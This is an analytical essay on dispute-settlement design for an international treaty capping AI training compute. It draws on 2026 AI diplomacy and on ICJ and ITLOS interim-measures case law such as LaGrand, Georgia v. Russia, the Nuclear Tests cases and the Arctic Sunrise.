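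Koremenos argues that governments choose dispute settlement clauses to fit the problem they face. States may disagree fiercely over which technical standard to adopt, but once they have chosen one, none gains by departing from it, so a dispute clause adds little. With many limits on pollution, each state does best by cheating while the others comply. Every party then has a reason to want an outsider who can settle disputes and set punishments, because otherwise everyone would cheat.

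A cap on training computation is mostly like the pollution limits. A state that secretly trained a larger model while its rivals held back could gain a lasting lead, and each government knows that the others are tempted. Koremenos's theory therefore implies that an AI agreement should have a third party with real authority. But she also expects that when an agreement depends on the resources of a few large states, they will demand special rights before they join, such as weighted votes or monitoring that applies only to others. The veto that Scher and colleagues give the United States and China in their draft treaty is one such right.

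Her figures on monitoring are consistent with this. Among disarmament agreements, 63 percent give an international organisation a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements include formal punishment provisions, compared with a much smaller share of the security agreements. States that limit their weapons seem more willing to accept outside monitoring than outside punishment. However, the data cover only what governments wrote into treaties, not how many governments stayed out of a treaty because of its dispute clause.

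Guzman, in *The Cost of Credibility*, explains why states leave out mandatory dispute settlement clauses even when cheating is a danger. Such a clause deters violations by making them more harmful to the violator. But when a violation does happen, the clause leaves the parties worse off overall. For example, the state that loses the case suffers damage to its reputation, and the winner does not gain an equal amount.

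Suppose, for illustration, that a party has a 10 percent chance of breaking the training cap, that a clause giving a tribunal jurisdiction would lower this to 8 percent, and that a breach would do 100 units of harm to the parties as a group. The clause then prevents 2 units of expected harm. With an 8 percent chance that there is still a breach to litigate, the clause is worth having as long as the litigation would do the parties less than 25 units of harm in total, because 8 percent of 25 is 2. If a model trained in breach of the cap could do catastrophic harm, the clause would be worth having even if litigation did the parties much more harm than that.

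That sum is for the parties as a group, but each government decides for itself. A state with most of the world's large data centres can expect to be the defendant more often than the claimant, so it would bear most of the burden. It may also doubt that a tribunal would restrain its rivals at all, in which case the 2 units drop out of its calculation.

### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

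Governments are still far from a treaty with a tribunal. The most prominent American document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee.

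Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt its controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. No foreign government is a party, so states have no claim under the accord to bring before a court.

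The United States and China talk about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that at their September summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side explained how this would work.

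The leading states seem less willing to accept a limit on AI development. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. OhmyNews, a South Korean outlet, reported that China's foreign ministry also dismissed calls for a slowdown that month and warned against fearmongering.

Both governments have also backed a text that discourages new institutions. In September the technology ministers of the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the largest economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which the United States had proposed. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the non-binding principles call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and China and Russia supported them. The G20 leaders are due to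 consider them in Florida in December. A government that has just endorsed this advice would find it awkward to propose a tribunal between states, even though a tribunal is not a regulator.

Britain wants more. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

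- People can keep AI under control and can tell when it is going wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the guardrails deals with disputes between governments. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham also acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

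Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months. His model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an anti-money-laundering body that the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts the countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then become wary of dealing with those countries, which gives their governments a strong reason to improve. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

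Under Trager's plan, an AI body would set safety standards for governments to write into law, and its members would trade AI technology only with states that met them. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold essential materials. Trager expects China and the United States to join if their trading partners do.

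This plan largely avoids the problem of consent, because a state can be listed without accepting anyone's jurisdiction. It is probably the most realistic current proposal. But the FATF has been much harder on weak states than on strong ones. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine pressed for this. A body that checks laws rather than data centres would also have trouble with a government that passed an excellent law and then ignored it for one secret project. And a state that believed it had been listed unfairly would want an independent review. The leading powers might accept a small review panel more readily than any other form of third-party settlement, since it would protect them from one another's accusations.

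### A strong tribunal among willing states

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that the next rank of states, often called middle powers, should go first, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They hope for a common programme in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than thirty political leaders have endorsed creating an international AI agency.

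Members of such a group could give a tribunal full compulsory jurisdiction, including the power to issue interim orders, because the governments most opposed to it would not be members. If an American company trained a model above the group's cap in Texas, the tribunal could not order the United States to stop the training. But if the company offered the model worldwide and Brazil allowed its sale, Japan could sue Brazil, and the tribunal could order Brazil to suspend sales until the case was decided. The company would lose customers in every member state that obeyed the rules.

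The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for using trade in this way. It barred its members from trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with states outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But the United States was one of the treaty's main supporters, and its chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. With AI, the restrictions would be aimed at the strongest producer.

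The middle powers also need the AI models they would be threatening to refuse. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* advises them to prioritize guaranteed access to the best models, and warns that either superpower could use their dependence to coerce them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the superpowers on its own, and that middle powers can keep meaningful technological independence only by acting together.

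States are finding it harder to act together. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The United States leads a rival coalition called Pax Silica, which includes Japan, South Korea and Australia. Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* describes a draft letter in which the State Department tells 35 governments that they cannot belong to both camps. The letter is about supply chains, not safety, but a government that receives it will think carefully before helping to shut American models out of its market.

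Even if the middle powers held firm, their tribunal could control sales but not training. A company could still use a forbidden model in its own laboratories, or supply it to its own government's armed forces, without needing customers in Brazil. If the danger is that a model escapes control during development, an order suspending sales would come too late and would not apply in the country where the model was being developed.

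### A weak clause that includes Washington and Beijing

The alternative is to write a dispute article mild enough for the United States and China to accept, in the hope that they will at least be bound by the agreement's rules. The Council of Europe convention comes closest to testing this approach, since its negotiators made substantial concessions to keep the United States involved.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes a choice in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty between depth (precise, demanding rules) and breadth (a text that many states would join). The European Commission and many EU governments chose breadth. They could accept a less demanding treaty because the EU's AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, pressed for flexibility about private companies. The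 final treaty exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with the private sector. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, writes that without this choice the United States might have left the talks.

The concessions secured only a signature from the United States, which signed in September 2024 and had still not ratified two years later. The European Union ratified in May 2026, and China took no part in the negotiations. The mild dispute article probably had little to do with the American failure to ratify, because American policy on AI changed completely when Trump returned to office in January 2025. But the episode shows that negotiators who give up a tribunal in return for participation may not get the participation.

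Javadi thinks a strict UN treaty on AI would probably fare like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. He would still prefer a binding treaty with fewer parties, which its members could then work to extend. He may be right for many uses of AI, but the argument is much weaker for a cap on the most capable systems, because nearly all the training runs that matter would take place outside the treaty.

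On the present evidence, neither the United States nor China would accept a tribunal that could halt one of its leading training runs. Negotiators could still include a tribunal by copying the structure of the UN Convention against Corruption. Compulsory settlement, with interim orders, would be the default, but a state could exclude it by declaration when it joined. The United States and China would almost certainly do so. Middle powers could still use the tribunal to enforce the rules against one another. The two leading states would still be bound by the cap, the reporting duties and the inspections, which the treaty should not let any state exclude.

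The treaty would also need to put states that make the declaration at a disadvantage, since otherwise many smaller states would follow the American and Chinese example. Members could reserve some benefits for states that accept the tribunal, such as automatic recognition of one another's safety tests. This might be decisive for a small country with a growing AI industry. The United States and China already have the chips and the models, so the other members would have to offer them access to customers and to the specialised machinery and materials that both countries' chip supplies depend on.

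## Can a tribunal give orders before its jurisdiction is settled?

If a treaty lets states exclude some disputes from its tribunal, a government accused of a forbidden training run will probably first argue that its dispute is excluded. Judges may need a year or more to decide whether it is. A tribunal that halts the run in the meantime may later find that it never had the power to do so.

The ICJ's power to make interim orders comes from Article 41 of its Statute, which does not mention jurisdiction. The Court may "indicate" any provisional measures that "ought to be taken" to preserve either side's rights, if it considers that circumstances require them. Lawyers argued for eighty years about whether this mild wording obliged states to obey.

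### Why interim orders bind

In Germany's case over the execution of Walter LaGrand, the International Court of Justice (2001) held that its interim orders are binding. The United States had relied on the English text of Article 41 of the Court's Statute, which gives the Court power to "indicate" measures rather than order them. The French text supports the opposite reading because it refers to measures that *must* be taken (*doivent être prises*). Both texts are equally authentic, so the Court applied a rule from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and looked for the meaning that best reconciled them in light of the Statute's purpose, which is to enable the Court to settle disputes by binding decisions. If a party could lawfully destroy the subject of a case while the judges were considering it, the final judgment would be useless.

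The drafting history was less helpful to the judges. In 1920 a Brazilian jurist, Raul Fernandes, twice proposed that the Court should "order" measures, and both times the drafters preferred a weaker verb because the Court had no means of enforcing its decisions. The judges answered that an order can be binding even if nobody can enforce it, which is equally true of final judgments. But the United States had a respectable argument that governments might accept binding judgments while giving the Court a more limited power before judgment. The International Court of Justice noted that its own case law had not settled the question when the American authorities acted, and it would have taken this into account if Germany had asked for compensation.

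The order in LaGrand's case required the United States to take "all measures at its disposal", but not to guarantee the result. Federal officials forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and the US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that the order was not binding. The judges found that the authorities could have done more, even in the few hours they had. By the same reasoning, a government ordered to stop a private company's training run could not meet its duty just by sending the company a copy of the order.

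### Five conditions

Article 41 gives no guidance on when circumstances "require" an order, so the judges have developed five conditions. Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025) traces the oldest to 1972 and the newest, plausibility, to *Belgium v. Senegal* in 2009. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture, and asked for an order to keep him in Senegal during the case. The table compares the Court's answers with those a claimant might give about a training run above the cap.

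| Condition | Belgium v. Senegal | Training run above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The Court appears to have jurisdiction (prima facie jurisdiction) | Met: both states had joined the Convention against Torture, which has a compromissory clause | The treaty has such a clause, but the accused state may invoke an exclusion |
| The rights claimed are plausible | Met: Belgium relied on a possible reading of the Convention | Each party has a right to the others' compliance with the cap |
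| The measures are linked to those rights | Met: Senegal could not try or extradite a man who had left | A halt would protect the right; publication of the model's design would not |
| The harm would be irreparable | Not met | A finished model is easy to copy, and its developers keep what they learned |
| The danger is urgent | Not met | The run will finish before the tribunal can give judgment |

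The last two conditions were not met in Belgium's case because Senegal formally assured the judges that it would not let Habré leave. (In 2012 the Court held that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite him, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.) A government accused of exceeding the cap could likewise promise to pause the run. Belgium could easily have found out if such a famous prisoner had left Senegal, but nobody outside a data centre can be sure that its chips are idle, so a tribunal should accept such a promise only if inspectors can check it.

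Plausibility is the most disputed requirement. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) describes how the Court has moved between two versions of the test. In some cases the Court has asked only whether the right could exist in law, but in most recent ones it has also wanted some evidence that the other side is violating it. When The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, for example, the judges relied on United Nations reports of atrocities. Beamguard wants the Court to apply the stricter version consistently, to make it harder for states to use interim orders for political effect, though she accepts that a lighter test suits a specialised body such as ITLOS.

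The stricter plausibility test would be hard for an honest claimant to meet in an AI dispute, because the accused state would hold the logs that could prove a breach. A government would also benefit from keeping inspectors out. An AI treaty could avoid these problems by providing that a refused inspection, together with outside evidence such as unusual electricity use, is enough to make a claim plausible.

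### How sure the judges must be

Britain made the first request to the ICJ for interim measures in 1951, when Iran was taking over the property of the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The Court granted an order because it could not assume in advance that the claim fell completely outside international jurisdiction. Judges Winiarski and Badawi Pasha dissented. They regarded interim measures as a barely tolerable interference in a sovereign state's affairs, and thought the Court should refuse them if there were weighty arguments against its jurisdiction. A year later the Court decided it had no jurisdiction, and the order lapsed.

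Hersch Lauterpacht proposed a middle course in the *Interhandel* case. Switzerland wanted to stop the United States from selling shares that a Swiss company claimed, and that the United States had seized as German property during the Second World War. In his separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 1957), Lauterpacht wrote that the Court could order interim measures if some instrument appeared on its face to give it jurisdiction and contained no reservation "obviously excluding" it. He thought Switzerland failed this test because the American declaration contained the self-judging clause on domestic jurisdiction. If the same reasoning applied to an AI treaty, a government with a self-judging security exclusion could escape interim orders as well as final judgments.

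The Court adopted essentially this test in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* cases of 1972. Iceland had announced that it would extend its fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles, and Britain and West Germany sued under 1961 agreements that sent such disputes to the Court. Iceland replied that the agreements had expired and did not appear. The judges held that they could order interim measures without being finally satisfied that they had jurisdiction, but not if they manifestly lacked it. They let British and German boats continue fishing within annual catch limits. In the British case, either party could have the measures reviewed before 15 August 1973 if the case was still pending (International Court of Justice, 1972). The Court confirmed its jurisdiction in February 1973, consistent with its preliminary assessment.

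For the next 35 years the judges usually noted a respondent's objections to jurisdiction and left them for later. This changed with *Georgia v. Russia* in 2008. Orders still contain the phrase "prima facie", but the judges now go through the objections one by one, often with the evidence for each, and in effect decide which side has the better argument so far. The two dissenters in 1951 wanted something close to this.

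The *LaGrand* judgment is the most likely reason for the change. If the Court turns out to lack jurisdiction, an order that a state may ignore does little harm, but a binding one restricts a state that may never have consented. Seven dissenting judges in *Georgia v. Russia* made this connection and wrote that the Court must be "all the more vigilant". The cases have also become more sensitive, with allegations of genocide and unlawful war, and a respondent is less likely to accept an order if the judges have not answered its objections.

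Looking more closely at jurisdiction has not made the results easy to predict. In 2016 Equatorial Guinea asked the Court to protect its vice-president from prosecution in France, relying partly on a UN convention against organised crime. The judges interpreted the convention immediately, decided that it did not appear to include the immunity rules Equatorial Guinea needed, and found no jurisdiction under it. In 2018 Qatar sued the United Arab Emirates under the convention against racial discrimination, and the question was whether a ban on discrimination by "national origin" covers discrimination by nationality. The judges made an order against the Emirates and left that question for later. In 2021 they decided that the ban does not cover nationality, and the case ended.

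### Three orders that outran jurisdiction

The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case began with a disagreement about science. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had divided the catch of a badly depleted fish under a 1993 treaty. In 1998 Japan began catching extra tuna under what it called an experimental programme, to find out whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand saw this as a way around the quotas. They began an arbitration under UNCLOS and asked ITLOS for interim measures.

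Japan argued that the dispute belonged under the tuna treaty. ITLOS thought that UNCLOS appeared to apply as well, and on 27 August 1999 it ordered Japan, Australia and New Zealand to stay within their last agreed quotas and to count any experimental catch against those quotas. In August 2000 the arbitral tribunal on whose behalf ITLOS had acted found, by four votes to one, that it had no jurisdiction, and it revoked the order. By then Japan had suspended its programme for most of a year to comply.

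The arbitrators held that the parties could not simply disregard the order's effects, and thought that it had influenced how the three governments approached the dispute. The loss to Japan was also modest, because fish left in the sea can be caught later, but an AI developer that stopped for a year might never catch up with its competitors.

Georgia sued Russia on 12 August 2008, at the end of a five-day war over South Ossetia and Abkhazia. It could not sue over the war itself, so it relied on the convention against racial discrimination and accused Russia of driving out ethnic Georgians. Russia raised three objections: the dispute was really about armed conflict, the convention did not apply outside Russian territory, and Georgia had not first tried to negotiate or use the convention's own procedures. On 15 October the Court voted eight to seven to order both states to refrain from racial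 discrimination and protect civilians in the two regions.

On 1 April 2011 the Court upheld the objection about negotiation, which ended the case. The judges had considered the same point in 2008, with much of the diplomatic record before them, and a bare majority had found Georgia's argument good enough. The case had introduced a stricter test, but the test did not prevent this mistake. The mistake did Russia little harm because the order mostly required conduct that international law already required.

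In *Ukraine v. Russia*, the Court issued a far more demanding order. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and claimed that it was stopping a genocide in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Two days later, Ukraine brought a case under the Genocide Convention, arguing that the accusation was false and that the Convention gave it a right not to be attacked on that basis. On 16 March, 18 days after Ukraine filed, the Court ordered Russia by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations immediately.

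On 2 February 2024, after hearing Russia's preliminary objections, the Court decided that it could not judge the invasion under the Genocide Convention. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had invoked the Convention in bad faith, an unlawful attack would break other rules of international law and not the Convention itself. They kept only Ukraine's request for a ruling that Ukraine had not committed genocide in the Donbas. Russia then filed counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide, and the Court admitted them in December 2025, so Ukraine now has to defend itself in a case it started to stop the invasion.

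Beamguard is right that the outcome exposed the Court to legitimate criticism, but the alternative was unattractive. The judges needed nearly two years to settle a new question about the Convention's meaning, and they could not have done so properly in 18 days while Russian troops were approaching Kyiv. The fault lay more in the treaty, which was written to prevent genocide and does not deal with false accusations of it.

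An AI treaty could have the same gap. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets members use force against a suspected superintelligence project on "credible evidence". Suppose one member bombed another's data centre on evidence that turned out to be invented. Under the Court's reasoning, a tribunal with jurisdiction only over breaches of the AI treaty might be unable to hear the victim's complaint, unless the treaty made an attack based on a false accusation a breach in itself.

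### What changed after LaGrand

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong. Saengkrai and Yüksel give a broader picture with a dataset of all 164 contentious cases brought to the ICJ between 1947 and 2024, 60 of which included at least one request for interim measures. They divided the requests into 252 items, following the parties' own numbering, and recorded whether the Court granted each in full, in part or not at all. They also counted 33 measures the Court ordered that no party had requested. They then compared the years before and after the 2001 judgment.

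| | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a request | 33 of 100 | 27 of 64 |
| Average number of items requested in those cases | 2.82 | 5.89 |
| Share of those cases in which the Court ordered something | 39% | 67% |
| Measures ordered without a request | 23 | 10 |
| Share of measures ordered unanimously | 53% | 41% |

States now ask for about twice as much in each request, which is the clearest change in their behaviour. The share of cases with a request also rose, but the increase was too small to be statistically significant. However, ten of the 33 earlier cases with a request were Yugoslavia's nearly identical 1999 suits against NATO members, and all ten requests failed. Without those suits, about 26 percent of the earlier cases would include a request, compared with 42 percent of the later ones. Applicants' earlier success rate would also rise from 39 to 57 percent,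 which would remove most of the apparent increase in the Court's willingness to order measures.

The judges have become more careful about what they order. Saengkrai and Yüksel found that they now more often narrow the subject of a requested measure, or impose on both sides a duty that the applicant sought only for its opponent. A government that asks a tribunal to freeze a rival's training could therefore have its own training frozen too.

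For AI, the most important result is that the chance of the Court refusing an item rose much less in disputes about armed hostilities or threats to human life than in other disputes. In those other disputes, it rose by about 30 percentage points, and the chance of a full grant fell by about 15. A complaint that a company has exceeded a computing limit seems to belong in this second group, unless the claimant can persuade the judges that the model threatens lives. The treaty's preamble could help by stating that the parties regard models above the limit as such a threat.

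Saengkrai and Yüksel claim only a correlation. States have hired more specialised lawyers since 2001 and may be making more ambitious requests, which would lead to more refusals even if the judges had not changed their approach. This explanation works less well for the fall in measures that nobody requested, since the judges alone decided whether to order those.

These percentages also give a rough idea of how often a court orders interim measures and later finds that it lacks jurisdiction. The ICJ made interim orders in 31 of the 60 cases. In three of the 31, brought by Britain against Iran, Georgia against Russia, and Qatar against the Emirates, it later found that it had no jurisdiction at all. In Ukraine's genocide case, it found that it had no jurisdiction over the main claim. A few of the others are still undecided, and some ended without a ruling on jurisdiction. Orders made with no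 jurisdiction at all have therefore been uncommon, at about one case in ten, but two of the three came after the judges began to look more closely.

### When the Court skips a condition

In 2024 and 2025 the judges disagreed about whether they had to take the five conditions in order. They had normally done so and stopped at the first one that failed, but in three refusals they went straight to a later one. Nicaragua had asked them to stop German military aid to Israel, and Mexico had asked for protection for its embassy in Quito after Ecuadorian police raided it. Both requests failed for lack of urgency and of a risk of irreparable harm, though the order in Nicaragua's case did not name any of the conditions. In September 2025 the Court refused to stop France from selling a Paris mansion claimed by Equatorial Guinea. It discussed only whether the right Equatorial Guinea claimed was plausible,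 although both sides had argued at length about jurisdiction.

Judge Yusuf called the practice unsound and hoped it was a temporary glitch. Judge Tladi had accepted it in Nicaragua's case but objected in Equatorial Guinea's, because the Court had not explained its choice of condition. Verfassungsblog objects that a state can ask again if circumstances change, and that the judges may then have to examine every condition they skipped the first time. It also argues that judges should not rely on a respondent's promises, as they did with Ecuador's, before checking that they have jurisdiction over the subject.

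The criticism is persuasive on predictability but weaker on fairness. An applicant must satisfy all five conditions, so failing any one defeats the request, whichever one the judges discuss. Skipping jurisdiction can even help the applicant, because a finding that the Court lacks jurisdiction can end the whole case at this stage, as it did in Sudan's suit against the Emirates. The practice would be dangerous only if the Court began to *grant* measures without checking all five conditions, which it has not done. A tribunal that had to rule on a training run within days would have good reason to refuse a hopeless request on its weakest point.

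### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold protects the claimant if the judges are slow, and a high one protects the respondent if they are wrong. Which matters more depends on the size of the two possible losses. Let *p* be the chance that the tribunal has jurisdiction and the claim is correct, *H* the harm if an unlawful run continues, and *C* the cost of halting a run that should have been left alone. Refusing the order has an expected cost of *pH*, and granting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The order does less damage on average if

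*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If an unlawful run and a mistaken halt would do equal harm, the claimant should have a better than even chance. If the unlawful run would do nine times as much harm, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough.

This suggests that a single threshold should not apply to every order. An order to preserve a data centre's logs places almost no burden on the accused state, so a tribunal could make it on Lauterpacht's undemanding test. A halt of several months is a much heavier burden, and before ordering one the judges should at least find that the claimant has the better argument on jurisdiction.

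The calculation leaves out the fact that governments object more to a mistake about jurisdiction than to other mistakes. A state may accept some risk that judges will misread the evidence in a dispute it agreed to submit, but it will resent an order in a dispute it deliberately excluded. Claimants will also describe almost any large model as catastrophically dangerous, which would push the threshold for jurisdiction towards zero. Both are reasons to keep a firm minimum standard for jurisdiction before ordering any halt, however serious the alleged danger.

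### What the treaty can settle in advance

Better drafting could have prevented most of the failures. The table shows how long each order stood before the ruling on jurisdiction and what an AI treaty could do about the same problem.

| Case | Time from order to ruling | Why jurisdiction failed | Provision for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Bluefin Tuna | 11 months | Another treaty had its own dispute article | Other agreements displace the tribunal only if they expressly state so |
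| Georgia v. Russia | 29 months | Georgia had not negotiated first | A state may request urgent measures without negotiating first |
| Qatar v. United Arab Emirates | 30 months | "National origin" did not include nationality | Definitions of the disputed terms, such as what counts as one training run |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 22 months | The Convention did not cover an attack based on a false accusation | Force based on a false accusation breaches the treaty |

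The delays are as troubling as the errors. A mistaken halt of two months is a nuisance, but one of 29 months could destroy a company. The treaty could require a final ruling on jurisdiction within, say, 60 days of any order to stop a run, and let the order expire if the tribunal missed the deadline. The accused state would then have an incentive to drag out the proceedings, so the tribunal should be able to extend the order while that state was causing the delay. A fixed date would also improve on the review clause in the Icelandic case, which applied only if a party requested a review.

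The agreement should make interim orders binding, as UNCLOS does, and should also cover what happens if the tribunal later finds that it lacks jurisdiction. Saengkrai and Yüksel note that in the cases brought by Georgia and Qatar, and in Ukraine's genocide case, once the ICJ found that it lacked jurisdiction, it did not address whether the respondent had breached the interim order. Some scholars argue that it could still have ruled on that question, because its power to make the order came from Article 41 of its Statute and not from the treaty in dispute.

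When it has jurisdiction, the International Court of Justice already judges the breach of an interim order separately from the underlying claim. In 2017, in a case brought by Ukraine, it ordered Russia not to maintain limits on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In January 2024 it found that Ukraine had not proved the ban on the Mejlis to be racial discrimination, but that Russia had still broken the order by keeping the ban. An AI treaty should extend this rule to cases in which the tribunal turns out to lack jurisdiction. Otherwise a government confident of its objections to jurisdiction could ignore an order to stop developing a model, finish the model and face no legal consequence if its objections succeeded.

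A state that obeys an interim order and then wins the case should have some remedy. The ICJ has never penalised a party for an unsuccessful request, and the law is unclear on whether a state that complied with an unfounded order can recover its losses. National courts often make a claimant promise to compensate the defendant if an injunction proves unjustified. Requiring a similar promise in an AI treaty would discourage governments from using interim orders to slow a competitor. The liability would have to be capped, because the cost of idle chips in a large data centre could otherwise deter all but the richest states from bringing complaints.

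The remaining arguments would be about exclusions. The narrow clause based on registered military sites has a further advantage here, because a tribunal could check the register on the day the request arrived.

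## What happens when a state rejects the tribunal or disobeys it

A government that denies a tribunal's jurisdiction can argue the point before the tribunal or refuse to take part, which lawyers call non-appearance. Iceland, France, Turkey and Iran stayed away from the ICJ in the 1970s, and the United States withdrew partway through the case Nicaragua brought against it. Under Article 53 of the ICJ's Statute, the state that appears can ask for a decision in its favour, but the judges must first confirm that they have jurisdiction and that the facts and the law support the claim. ITLOS and Annex VII tribunals follow nearly the same rule. An absent state therefore does not lose automatically, the way a defendant might in a national civil court.

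UNCLOS requires a tribunal to give both sides a chance to be heard before it makes an interim order, but it has no rule for a state that declines. Burke (2013) points out that ITLOS first had to fill this gap in the *Arctic Sunrise* case and relied on ICJ decisions to do so. Under ITLOS's order in *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case (Kingdom of the Netherlands v. Russian Federation)* (2013), an absent state is still a party, with a party's rights and duties. The state that appears should not be worse off because its opponent stayed away, so the judges assess both sides' rights on the best evidence available.

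A government that stays away from the proceedings can still have its main argument considered, without having to answer questions about it. Absent governments usually send a letter or publish a paper arguing that the tribunal has no jurisdiction, and the judges will read it because they must check their own jurisdiction. An absent government gives up the chance to present its own evidence, but in a dispute about a training run this might work to its advantage, because only it has the logs. An AI treaty should therefore let the tribunal presume that missing logs would have supported the complaint.

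### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

From 1966 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, and some of the fallout reached Australia and New Zealand. Both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in May 1973. The French government wrote to the court that the case was plainly outside its jurisdiction, partly because France had excluded national defence when it accepted that jurisdiction, and took no further part. On 22 June the judges voted eight to six for an order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on either country's territory.

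France tested again in July and August 1973 and from June to September 1974. The Court did not rule that its interim orders were binding until *LaGrand*, so France could treat this one as advice. France also withdrew its optional clause declaration in January 1974, but the two cases continued.

France was meanwhile preparing to test underground. Between June and October 1974 its new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his ministers announced several times that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. On 20 December the Court held by nine votes to six that these public statements legally bound France and that there was therefore nothing left to decide. It never decided whether it had jurisdiction or whether the tests had been lawful. Four dissenting judges objected that Australia had asked for a ruling on legality as well as an end to the tests.

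France kept its promise to stop testing in the atmosphere. When it announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The judges refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

A government that had ignored an order to stop a training run could end a case in the same way, by finishing its model and then promising not to train another. An AI treaty should state that, even after such a promise, the tribunal can rule on the completed breach and on what happens to the finished model. The tribunal would also need to read the promise closely, because a pledge to end "pre-training above the cap" could leave the government free to do the same work under another name.

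### Russia and the Arctic Sunrise

On 18 September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to board the *Prirazlomnaya*, an oil platform owned by the Russian company Gazprom. The platform was in Russia's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state controls resources but foreign ships may sail freely. The next day, armed officers of Russia's Federal Security Service boarded the activists' Dutch-flagged ship from a helicopter (Guilfoyle and Miles 2014, *Provisional Measures and the MV Arctic Sunrise*). They arrested the 30 people connected with the protest, and the authorities towed the ship to Murmansk. Prosecutors first charged the group with piracy, although President Putin said they were obviously not pirates.

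The Netherlands started an Annex VII arbitration on 4 October and, after the compulsory two-week wait, asked ITLOS for interim measures on 21 October. Russia replied the next day that it would not take part. It cited a statement it made when it ratified UNCLOS in 1997, in which it rejected compulsory settlement of disputes about law enforcement "in regard to the exercise of sovereign rights or jurisdiction". Russia's embassy wrote again on 6 November to object to a submission from Greenpeace, and insisted that doing so did not count as participation.

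Article 298 of UNCLOS lets states exclude law enforcement disputes only if they concern fishing or marine research. ITLOS provisionally read Russia's 1997 statement as excluding only those disputes, so it did not cover the boarding of a protest ship. A broader reading would have made the statement a reservation that UNCLOS forbids. Russia had little ground to object, because in the same statement it had opposed other states' attempts to change the treaty by declaration. Guilfoyle and Miles note that even the Russian judge, Golitsyn, who voted against the order, did not dispute this reading.

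On 22 November, 49 days after the arbitration began, ITLOS voted 19 to two to order Russia to release the ship and everyone detained as soon as the Netherlands provided a bank guarantee of 3.6 million euros. The bank would pay Russia any money the arbitrators later found that the Netherlands owed it. ITLOS did not grant the Dutch request to suspend the criminal proceedings. The ICJ has never ordered such a bond as an interim measure, but in an AI dispute one could secure a claimant's promise to pay for losses from a halt that proved mistaken.

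The Netherlands quickly provided the guarantee. Russia said it would not comply, but Russian courts had begun granting the activists bail in the days before the order, and the last of them got it on 28 November. They still could not leave the country. On 18 December the Russian parliament approved an amnesty that covered them, and the foreign activists went home at the end of the month. Russia kept the ship until the following summer.

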